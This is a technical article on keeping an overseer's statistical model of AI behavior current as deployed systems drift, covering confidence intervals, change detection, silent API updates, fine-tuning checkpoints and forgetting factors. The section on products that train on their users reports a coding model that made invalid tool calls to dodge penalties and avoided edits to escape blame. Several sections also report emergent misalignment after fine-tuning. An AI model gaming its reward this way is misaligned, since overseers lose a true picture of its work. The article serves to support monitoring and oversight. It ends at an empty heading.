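# Keeping an overseer's statistical model of AI behavior current as the system drifts

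## What does a statistical model of an AI system's behavior record, and how does it go out of date?

Organizations that deploy an AI system can seldom read all of its output, so they read a sample and infer how the system behaves in general, such as how often it breaks a rule or refuses a harmless request. The overseer is the person, team or program that draws the sample and acts on what it finds. The overseer gives each interaction it examines a number called the monitored score. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the answer broke a rule and 0 if it did not. The overseer's behavior model is its statistical estimate of how the system behaves, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. This model describes the system as it was during sampling. AI systems change, sometimes without notice, so a behavior model can be wrong even if every observation in it was correct.

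Suppose an assistant answers questions from the public, and its operator forbids it to recommend doses of prescription drugs. The overseer picks answers at random and passes them to a judge, either a human or a second AI model, who scores each answer 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant breaks the rule in 2% of its answers. The score ignores severity, so a slightly careless remark about aspirin and a lethal recommendation both count as 1. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, advises assessors to keep the severity of failures visible for this reason. But zeros and ones are the easiest scores to calculate with, and most of the difficulties of a changing system already appear with them.

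### How precise is an estimated rate?

Let p be the true rate of violations and n the number of answers in the sample. If the answers are independent and each breaks the rule with probability p, the share of violations in the sample has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance. If p is 2%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points after 100 answers, 0.44 after 1,000 and 0.14 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many answers. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, so an estimate of 2% from 10,000 answers gives an interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%.

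The formula is misleading when there are few observations. If an assistant breaks a rule in 2% of its answers, an overseer who reads 100 answers has a 13% chance of finding no violation. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as though the assistant were certain never to break the rule. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with known true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 observations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a true rate of 2%, they contain it only about 87% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it come from samples without a violation.

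Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older correction for proportions, or a Bayesian calculation that is just as easy. In the Bayesian calculation, the overseer first treats every violation rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After some answers have been checked, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta distribution whose parameters are 1 plus the number of violations and 1 plus the number of compliant answers, so each new answer raises one of the parameters by 1. After 100 answers without a violation, the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 3.6%, which still contains the true rate of 2%.

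The uncertainty matters because the overseer has to act on the estimate. In Zhao's invented customer-support example, the operator accepts a service only if the upper 95% bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The service has an estimated rate of 1.8%, but it does not pass because the upper bound is 2.9%.

According to Zhao, all of this requires that the tests be independent draws from the same mix of requests that the system receives in use, that the configuration stay fixed, and that the judge be accurate. More observations reduce the sampling error if these conditions hold, but they don't correct for a condition that fails.

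If the developer retrains the assistant and the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the overseer's 10,000 answers from before the change will bias its estimate. After another 1,000 answers, the average over all 11,000 will be about 2.2%. The formula still gives a standard error of 0.14 points, and hence an interval from 1.9% to 2.5%, because the standard error measures only chance variation, not bias. The present rate is thirteen standard errors above the estimate. In general, if the overseer pools m observations from before a change with k from after it, the estimate falls short of the present rate by a fraction m/(m + k) of the change. Here the overseer would need 10,000 new answers to close half of the gap. With only 1,000 old answers, it would need only 1,000 new ones.

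### Estimating the rate and raising an alarm

An overseer of a changing system has to estimate the present rate and raise an alarm when the rate changes. These two jobs are easily confused because both start from the same scores. An estimate is always available and is judged by how close it is to the true rate, whereas an alarm is a decision that can come too early, too late or not at all. An average over the latest 200 answers, for instance, reflects a change fairly soon, but its standard error is one percentage point, so it varies between 0 and 4% even while the assistant stays the same. If the overseer raised an alarm at every such movement, colleagues would soon ignore the alarms.

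A false alarm is one raised when no change has occurred. The average run length (ARL) is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes, so longer is better. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes the usual aim as making the average delay as short as possible while keeping the ARL above a tolerable level. The delay can depend on when the change comes and on the scores just before it, so theorists often minimize the worst-case delay.

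The two aims conflict, and a crude rule is enough to see how sharply. In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart, who worked on industrial quality control, proposed raising an alarm as soon as a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. An overseer can do likewise with batches of 100 answers, and raise an alarm when a batch contains too many violations. The binomial distribution then gives the following averages, if the rate doubles from 2% to 4% at the start of a batch:

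| Violations in a batch that trigger an alarm | ARL at a steady 2% | Average detection delay after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 6,500 answers | about 470 answers |
| 7 or more | about 24,600 answers | about 940 answers |
| 8 or more | about 107,000 answers | about 2,100 answers |

If the overseer reads one answer in a hundred, a delay of 2,100 observations means that the assistant has given about 210,000 answers at the higher rate, with about 4,200 more violations than before. With the lowest threshold, there are about 950 more violations. Shewhart's rule discards each batch when the next one arrives, and Halme and Koivunen note that this can make it very slow to detect small changes. Better rules improve the trade-off between delay and false alarms, but none eliminates it.

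The average run length (ARL) is rather misleading because a false alarm can come much sooner than the average. With a threshold of six violations, the overseer waits an average of 6,500 answers for a false alarm but has a 27% chance of getting one within the first 2,000.

### Where drift comes from

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of the monitored score. This definition deliberately includes changes in the AI system, in what people ask of it, and in how the judge grades its answers, since all of them alter the scores.

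Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, is the most obvious source of drift. The developer knows when it happened, but a customer who rents the model from a provider may not. Zhao counts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), standing instructions, text-generation settings, document search, filters, caching and request routing as parts of a service's configuration. A provider can change any of these without telling customers or renaming the product. Under continual learning, the system keeps training while in service, so there may be no single date when it changed.

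Behavior can also drift while the weights stay fixed. A language model's answer depends on its context, the text in its input, which grows during a long task. *Agent Drift* (2026), a study of language-model agents working in groups, identifies accumulating context and shifting inputs as mechanisms of drift, and reports that drift resumed after a correction unless operators kept managing both. The topics users bring can also change. Suppose the assistant breaks its rule in 1% of ordinary conversations and 11% of medical ones, and one conversation in ten is medical. The overall rate is 2%. If the medical share doubles, the rate rises to 3% with no change in the assistant.

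The shape of a change, like its source, affects which old records are still useful. A sudden change has one change point, the unknown time at which the distribution shifts, and everything recorded before it describes the system's old behavior. Gradual drift has no single change point, and records become less useful over time. A recurring change brings back earlier behavior, for example when a provider withdraws an update or when weekend users differ from weekday users, and old records become useful again.

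### Deployed models as dependent processes

This kind of monitoring developed in factories as statistical process control, which is used to distinguish ordinary variation in a production process from faults. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models need the same kind of monitoring, and that the unit of analysis should be the whole interaction rather than a single question and answer.

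The record of each interaction consists of a prompt with its context, the model's response, and any feedback that a user or a software tool gives afterwards, which may enter the next prompt. Each response is therefore a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the history so far. The distribution may also differ from one step to the next because the model or its surroundings have changed. The overseer computes a score from every completed interaction, and an alarm sounds the first time some statistic of the scores to date exceeds a threshold. The overseer sets this threshold to limit false alarms under a reference regime. Xie would have the alarm lead to a definite action, such as recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. This monitoring is meant to detect whether the system's behavior has changed, whereas most evaluation measures whether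 an answer is good.

Xie offers a position and a notation but no experiments. The case for treating the scores as dependent is still strong, because it follows from how conversations work. The alarm rules in the factory analogy carry over to AI more easily than the idea of a settled normal state to compare against, which machines usually have. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) argue in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* that agents drift naturally as they interact and that this makes a fixed baseline useless. Xie concedes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for such systems.

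Dependence between scores makes the usual standard error wrong. The variance of an average of n scores is the variance of one score divided by n only if the scores are uncorrelated. Otherwise the overseer must multiply that result by 1 + 2Σ(1 − h/n)ρₕ, where ρₕ is the correlation between scores h steps apart and the sum runs from h = 1 to n − 1. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this correction to counts of alerts. If neighboring scores have correlation ρ and the correlation shrinks geometrically with distance (ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on), the factor approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for large n. The n scores then carry as much information about the average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the overseer's 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 3,333 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.24 points instead of 0.14.

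Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured 66 quantities turn by turn in 202 conversations between people and language models. Across the ten families of measures that the paper tabulates, the average correlation between neighboring turns, ρ, ranged from 0.057 to 0.928. At the upper end, 11,639 pairs of turns carried only as much information as about 435 independent pairs. Schessl found 81 significant associations when treating all turns as independent, but 34 of them (42%) were no longer significant after a correction for dependence. The data come from only five users, and the highest correlations are for running totals, which necessarily resemble their previous values. Scoring each answer 0 or 1 does not build in this dependence, so the correlation between scores may well be much lower, but an overseer has to measure it.

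Correlation also arises within groups of related items, whatever their order. Miller compared the simple standard error with a clustered one, which accounts for correlation within each group, on three tests for language models. The clustered error was three times as large on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. For the assistant, the natural group is the conversation. If 10,000 answers came from 1,000 conversations of ten answers each, and all the answers within a conversation always had the same result, the overseer would effectively have 1,000 independent observations and a standard error of 0.44 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, intervals based on the clustered formula also contain the true value less often than they should.

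Dependence between answers can distort alarms more than estimates. Standard calculations of the average run length (ARL) take the inverse of the chance of a false alarm at each observation. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, point out that this is valid only for independent observations. Suppose the assistant's violations always come in pairs, because a user who gets a forbidden answer asks a follow-up and gets another. The rate is still 2%, and the standard error grows by a factor of only 1.4. But a batch of 100 answers now contains six or more violations 7.8% of the time instead of 1.5%, and the ARL drops from about 6,500 answers to under 1,300.

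One remedy is to predict each score from those before it and monitor the prediction errors, which should be uncorrelated if the prediction is good. However, Larsen and colleagues report from earlier work that, with positively correlated data, such a monitor has a high chance of catching a shift at the first observation after it but a lower chance at later ones, because the predictions adapt to the new level. Spacing the observations further apart also helps, since correlation depends on how fast one samples compared with how fast a disturbance fades. The assistant's overseer can take a single answer from each conversation, which removes the link between successive turns. Separate conversations may still be affected by the same faulty document or public drug scare, though, and a week of violations from such a cause looks very much like a change in the assistant.

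## Does AI behavior change suddenly or gradually?

An overseer should discard old records if the system changes suddenly, discount them if it changes gradually, and keep them for later if it changes in cycles. Researchers have mostly found sudden changes in models that customers rent over the internet and gradual ones inside long conversations. But the detectors that found the sudden changes could detect almost nothing else, so the evidence is biased toward sudden changes.

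### How often do rented models change without notice?

Customers usually reach a model through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts prompts and returns answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before choosing each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these log-probabilities. These values vary a little between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests in the same batch affect the calculation. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log-probability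 over the latest 24 samples and over the 24 before them, then took the mean absolute difference between the two averages across tokens. They reported a change only if this difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers. The endpoints' observation periods add up to 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every fourteen months. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, account for 34 of the 37. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years (0.27 a year), while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years (1.1 a year). OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, although a true rate of 0.43 a year would still produce no changes over that period 5% of the time.

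Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. xAI and Fireworks did not answer the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One suspected change, at the provider Chutes, probably only altered how the service labels its tokens. Even a real change in log-probabilities may not matter to an overseer, because new hardware can shift them without making the assistant recommend any extra doses.

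A more serious limitation for this question is that the rule compares only neighboring days. If a log-probability fell by one unit over thirty days, neighboring days would differ by only about 0.03, far below the threshold of 1.0. The study shows that jumps happen and roughly how often, but it has almost no power to detect slow drift.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable token, and so give the same answer every time, unless two tokens are tied for first place. A prompt that produces such a tie is called a border input. A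 tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and an endpoint that used to give two different answers then gives only one. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of a small change falls to zero if one token leads, but grows without limit for almost every kind of small change if two or more are tied.

Border inputs are easy to find. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that drew different answers. They then took three samples per prompt every day for 23 days on 53 endpoints. On eight endpoints, the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. A public changelog confirms one of these changes: on January 29, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Because a change breaks the tie between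 answers, an overseer has to look for new border inputs after each update.

Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 a year per endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the sample is small. If changes arrive independently, eight events are compatible with any rate from 1.0 to 4.7 a year, and the researchers chose their endpoints largely because they were cheap. If an overseer needs a month to collect a sample, the chance that the system changes in the meantime is 7% at the log-probability study's rate and 18% at 2.4 a year.

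### What does a model's name guarantee?

Some model changes are documented in release notes, but customers who don't read the notes may miss them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, about one every two months. All nine developers offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to, and only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety evaluation. A single rater scored the companies on disclosure, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores don't measure how the models behave.

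AI systems have changed their behavior, sometimes a great deal, while keeping the same name. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models, but those versions were openly identified as different. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that in long conversations the balance between harm and help had reversed by the second test.

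A dated model name gives better but incomplete protection against drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers that one fixed model version gave in June and August. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began to refuse two veterinary questions. The paper concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed, since the provider can alter the software around them. Because the components of a bias can change separately, an overseer who tracks only one summary score can miss drift altogether.

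The most dramatic case is also the least convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same test on the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper infers an unannounced update. Eight exact zeros could equally come from a fault in the test, such as answers that the scoring program could no longer parse, although the paper reports verifying the protocol and the endpoint. Even if the model did change, two sets of runs a month or two apart cannot show whether it changed suddenly or gradually.

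A change may also affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded the answers of its Claude models in 2025. At their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went unnoticed for weeks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reseller that deliberately sends a fraction π of requests to a cheaper substitute model. The distribution of answers is then (1 − π) times the original model's plus π times the substitute's. If the assistant breaks its rule in 2% of answers and a substitute would do so in 4%, sending 16% of requests to the substitute raises the overall rate only to 2.32%. That rise of 0.32 percentage points is less than one standard error for a sample of 1,000 answers, so this sudden change is as hard to see as slow drift.

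### Fine-tuning, checkpoint by checkpoint

Fine-tuning produces many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers can test each one. They have done this most closely for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, causes it to misbehave on unrelated questions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared their checkpoints with those of copies trained on secure code. For each comparison, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model graded the results. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the two copies scored alike up to step 8, when the copy trained on insecure code had learned 93% of the coding task, and then that copy's scores fell sharply. Such onsets are hard to predict. Only 2 of the 12 models became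 misaligned in both of their training runs, and for one of those, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test sentences, misaligned all 12 models, on average after only 39% of the task.

The onset appears late partly because Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the two copies show no statistically significant difference. A slow decline is not statistically significant at first, so under this definition it appears to begin later than it does.

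In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model began to misbehave soon after training started. About 40 safe examples then seemed to cure it so thoroughly that more risky training had no effect, but this was largely an artifact of the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky training made the model misbehave again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the model's weights that coincided with the change in behavior, and found no consistent one.

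Rao and colleagues discuss another reason to doubt apparent jumps, which is that coarse scores can make smooth changes look abrupt. Their own study counts a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean falls steadily from 90 to 10. During the first half of the fall, fewer than 2.5% of answers score below 30. During the next quarter the share climbs to 50%, and by the end it is 98%. An overseer who records only whether each answer counts as misaligned would see almost no change for a long time and then something close to a jump, but could have seen the decline much earlier in the judge's raw scores.

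Other measurements look gradual. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), misalignment in most cases rose logarithmically, with some fluctuations, as training loss (the model's error on its training examples) fell. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a steady change during ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The similarity between the model's internal representation of refusal and the original one fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while harmful requests succeeded more often.

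Whether a change looks sudden or gradual also depends on how often one measures. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the share of misaligned answers after each of three passes through the training data was 31.9%, 33.0% and 33.5%. Nearly all of the rise must have come during the first pass, but one measurement per pass can't show how suddenly it happened. Behavior can also change after a plateau. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a technique suppressed misalignment throughout the first pass, but the misalignment returned as training continued. More frequent measurements are coming for other behaviors. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tests models' tendency to yield to users at 741 checkpoints.

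An overseer outside the developer's company sees almost none of a model's training. If the developer fine-tunes a model for a week and releases only the last checkpoint, customers see a sudden change on release day, even if behavior changed gradually during training.

### Products that train on their users

The curve does reach customers if the developer releases checkpoints as it makes them. The software company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, uses these to update all the weights, tests the result for regressions, and deploys it. One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor says that releasing a checkpoint of Tab, its code-completion model, and gathering the data for the next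 training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Such a system technically changes in sudden steps at known times, but it is more useful to treat the change as gradual because each step can be too small to detect. Suppose the violation rate doubled from 2% to 4% over twenty versions, or just over four days. Each version would add 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error of a rate estimated from 100 answers per version is 1.4 points.

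Jackson and colleagues describe two such drifts. The training process at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. It made edits less and less often until staff noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward. Every version has to pass regression tests before release, so the decline presumably came in steps too small to fail them.

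Both figures for the time between versions come from one company's accounts of its own products. They show that live updating happens at this speed, but not how common that is or how much behavior typically changes in a month.

### Drift within a conversation

Models also change their behavior as a conversation gets longer, even though their weights stay the same. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several such findings. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds, and suggested that the instructions lose influence as other text accumulates. Robinette and colleagues found in 2026 that compliance falls systematically as conversations get longer, across several types of model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality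 the provider specified, and relates it to how models without a human partner tend to settle into the manner their training reinforced most.

The drift is far from universal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures, turn by turn, how closely the internal activity of three open models resembles that of a standard assistant. The resemblance most often fell in conversations about philosophy or therapy, sometimes rose during writing tasks, and generally remained steady during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, finds that drift is common in 57 long coding sessions, the longest of which ran to at least 1,242 turns. Across 23 models, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points on a judge's scale of 0 to 3, so at least one model showed none. Session length may explain the disagreement, but the two papers also measure different things, internal activity in the first and answers in the second.

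This kind of drift usually starts again with each new conversation, so it may not show up in scores tracked by date. Suppose the assistant breaks its rule in 1% of early answers and 5% of late ones, and a quarter of all answers are late. The overall rate is 2% every month. If users begin to hold longer conversations and half of the answers are late, the rate rises to 3%. The system will then seem to have deteriorated, unless the overseer has recorded the turn number with each score and can see that only the mix of early and late answers has changed. If an agent works for weeks within a single context, the drift is gradual in calendar time too.

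### Daily and weekly rhythms

Researchers have studied recurring change less. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, collecting about 7,200 answers. They kept the version, settings and prompt constant. Periodic variation accounted for about 20% of the variance in average performance, in a pattern consistent with interacting daily and weekly rhythms.

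The cause is unknown. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention that some providers might switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy, which would produce such a rhythm, but nobody has shown that this happened here. An overseer who samples on weekday mornings one month and at weekends the next could mistake the cycle for drift. Log-probability tracking uses 24-hour windows, which average out a daily rhythm but not a weekly one.

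### Sorting the cases

| Shape seen by the overseer | Cases | Pace | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Silent updates, redirected model names, releases of fine-tuned models | About 0.9 to 2.4 changes per endpoint per year; every two months for "deepseek-chat" | The detection rules favor jumps, and providers have confirmed few of them |
| Gradual | Live-trained products, long conversations | A new version every few hours; drift within as few as eight rounds | One company's own account; large differences between models and topics |
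| Recurring | Daily and weekly rhythms | Every day and every week | One model and one task |

A case can move from one row to another. Fine-tuning is gradual for a developer who tests every checkpoint but sudden for the customer. Substituting another model is gradual rather than sudden if a reseller diverts a slowly growing share of requests to it.

The evidence is weakest on slow drift in ordinary rented models between releases. None of these studies measured such a model's rate of rule-breaking daily for months. The long series record log-probabilities or answers to a physics task, and the studies of harmful behavior mostly compare two dates. Slow drift may be rare, or detection rules that compare one day with the next may have missed it.

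## How much weight should old observations keep?

Averaging over more answers reduces chance error, but the additional answers are older and describe the system less well if it is changing. The right amount of history depends on how fast the violation rate changes compared with how noisy the scores are. The simplest approach is to fix that amount in advance, with either a window or a forgetting factor.

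A window's estimate is the plain average of the latest n scores. With a forgetting factor λ, the overseer computes an exponential average:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × newest score

A score that is j answers old then has a weight of (1 − λ)λʲ. If λ is 0.99, the newest score has a weight of 1%, and the one from 100 answers earlier has 0.37%. *Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Dynamic Environments* (Hammer and Yazidi, 2019) shows that when scores are 0 or 1, a compliant answer multiplies the estimated violation rate by λ, and a violation multiplies the estimated compliance rate by λ. The plain average of all n scores to date follows the same update rule with λ = (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows, so the average responds more and more slowly to change. If the rate never changes, the plain average has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator, and any forgetting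 wastes data.

An exponential average stores only one number, while a window has to store every score inside it. *NEWMA* (Keriven, Garreau and Poli, 2018) counts this as an advantage for both memory and privacy. If every score is 0 or 1, the memory saving is trivial, because a thousand scores fit into 125 bytes.

### The best length for a window

Suppose the violation rate rises steadily by d per answer. If the newest score has age 0, the average age of the scores in a window is (n − 1)/2, so the estimate lags behind the present rate by about dn/2. The variance of the estimate is σ²/n, where σ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single score. The expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

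d²n²/4 + σ²/n

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The derivative with respect to n is d²n/2 − σ²/n², which is zero when

n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3)

The violation rate of the assistant that trains on its users doubles from 2% to 4% over twenty versions. If the overseer reads 100 answers per version, the rate rises by 0.00001 per answer read. At a rate of 2%, σ² is 0.0196 and the best window is about 732 answers, or a little over seven versions. The lag is then 0.37 percentage points and the standard error is 0.52, which gives a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of 0.63 points. The typical error would be 1.4 points with only the latest version's answers and 1.05 points with all 2,000. The variance of a score increases with the rate, so the best window grows to about 916 answers by the time the rate reaches 4%.

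| Rise in the rate per 1,000 answers | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | about 15,800 answers | 0.14 points |
| 0.1 points | about 3,400 answers | 0.29 points |
| 1 point | about 730 answers | 0.63 points |

An overseer seldom knows the drift in advance, but a rough guess is enough. In the example, any window between 500 and 1,000 answers has a typical error within 7% of the minimum. Overestimating the drift threefold makes the window about half as long as it should be and increases the typical error by 21%. Underestimating it threefold makes the window twice as long as it should be and increases the error by 33%, so a shorter window is better when in doubt. A monitor can also set the length from the scores, though this is harder.

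*Notes on forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) gives an example of such a flat minimum. For a series of 99 observations that moved slowly up and down, the typical forecast error was 104 with a window of 3 observations, 102 with a window of 5, and 104 with a window of 9. The error was 122 with a window of 1 and 118 with a window of 19. The minimum looks flatter here than it would for an overseer, because a forecast error also includes the noise in the next observation, which no window can reduce.

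If the rate drifts at a fixed pace per day, reading more answers reduces the error less than it would for a constant rate. When an overseer reads ten times as many answers a day, the rate drifts a tenth as much between one answer and the next. In the example, the best window grows from 732 to about 3,400 answers but covers less than half as many days. The typical error falls from 0.63 to 0.29 points, a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for a constant rate. Correlation between scores also lengthens the best window. The correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example triples the variance, so the best window grows by a factor of the cube root of 3, from 732 to about 1,056 answers.

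Nau describes a forecasting method that removes the lag altogether by estimating the trend, but the trend is itself hard to estimate. If the overseer fits a straight line to all 2,000 answers, the standard error at the newest end of the line is 2σ/√n, or 0.63 points. The 732-answer window has the same typical error, so fitting the line is no better unless the drift continues at the same pace for longer.

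### Which forgetting factor matches a window?

The average age of the scores in an exponential average, each counted by its weight, is λ/(1 − λ). Hammer and Yazidi give its variance, once the average has been running for a long time, as σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). Now let

λ = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

If λ = (n − 1)/(n + 1), then 1 − λ = 2/(n + 1) and 1 + λ = 2n/(n + 1). The average age becomes (n − 1)/2 and the variance σ²/n, the same as for a window of n answers. When the rate drifts steadily, the two estimators have the same lag and noise, so the formula for the best window also gives the best forgetting factor. For example, a window of 732 answers corresponds to λ = 731/733, or about 0.9973.

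They differ after a jump. Suppose the rate goes from 2% to 4% at once. The window contains no old scores after 732 answers, but the exponential average still gives them a weight of λ⁷³², which is about e⁻², or 13.5%. The average estimates are:

| Answers since the jump | Window of 732 | Exponential average, λ = 731/733 |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | 2.50% | 2.79% |
| 366 | 3.00% | 3.26% |
| 732 | 4.00% | 3.73% |
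| 1,464 | 4.00% | 3.96% |

Stotsky (2025), in *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates*, objects to exponential forgetting because its long tail of old data slows adaptation to sudden changes. When the exponential average and the sliding window use data of the same average age, this is true only late in the adjustment. The exponential average is closer to the new rate for about the first 580 answers after the change, and the window is closer after that. Over the whole transition, the two estimators' shortfalls add up to the same total, but the sum of their squares is a quarter smaller for the exponential average.

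Nau prefers exponential weights for another reason. A violation raises the window's estimate by 0.14 points when it enters and lowers it by the same amount when it drops out 732 answers later, although nothing has happened to the assistant at that moment. In Nau's series, the exponential average had a smaller forecast error than the window at all four average ages compared, and the difference was largest for the longest memory (106 versus 118). This is a single series, but it moves up and down instead of drifting steadily, which is when the shape of the weights should matter.

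The window still has one clear advantage, because an overseer who learns that a batch of scores was faulty can be sure it will be gone from the window after n more answers. Stotsky combines the two methods by applying exponential weights inside a finite window.

### Discounted counts of violations

The Beta distribution can also forget. The overseer keeps a count S of violations and a count F of compliant answers, and multiplies both by λ before adding each new score x:

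S ← λS + x
F ← λF + (1 − x)

The present rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. Raj and Kalyani propose this update in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose success rates it has to learn. *Active Search for High Recall* (2017) offers a choice between discounted counts and counts from a window. *Autodiscover* (2026) uses discounted counts in software that recommends papers for systematic literature reviews.

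*Thompson Sampling in Dynamic Systems for Contextual Bandit Problems* (2013) interprets discounting as a change to Bayes' rule. Before adding a new observation, one raises the old distribution to the power λ, which flattens it. For a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, this multiplies S and F by λ and leaves the 1s unchanged.

The overseer should not discount the 1s, which represent its initial belief that every rate is equally likely. In *Bayesian Basin Tracking*, Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues (2026) discount this initial belief along with the observations when they track how often a simulated physical system settles into each of its stable states. This can be dangerous when violations are rare. Suppose the violation rate is 2%, λ is 99/101 (equivalent to a window of 100), and the assistant happens to give 200 compliant answers in a row. If the overseer has discounted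 everything, the upper end of its 95% interval is then about 0.3%, far below the true rate. If it has kept the 1s, the upper end is about 7%.

However, the 1s bias the estimate, and forgetting keeps the bias from ever disappearing. If an assistant's true violation rate is 2% and λ = 99/101, the counts add up to only about 50, of which one on average is a violation, so the mean of the Beta distribution is about 3.8%. With λ = 731/733 it is still 2.3%. The overseer can avoid this by reporting S/(S + F) as the estimate and using the Beta distribution only for the interval. Another solution is a better initial belief. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a version in which the counts decay toward whatever starting values the user chooses.

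### How uncertain is a discounted estimate?

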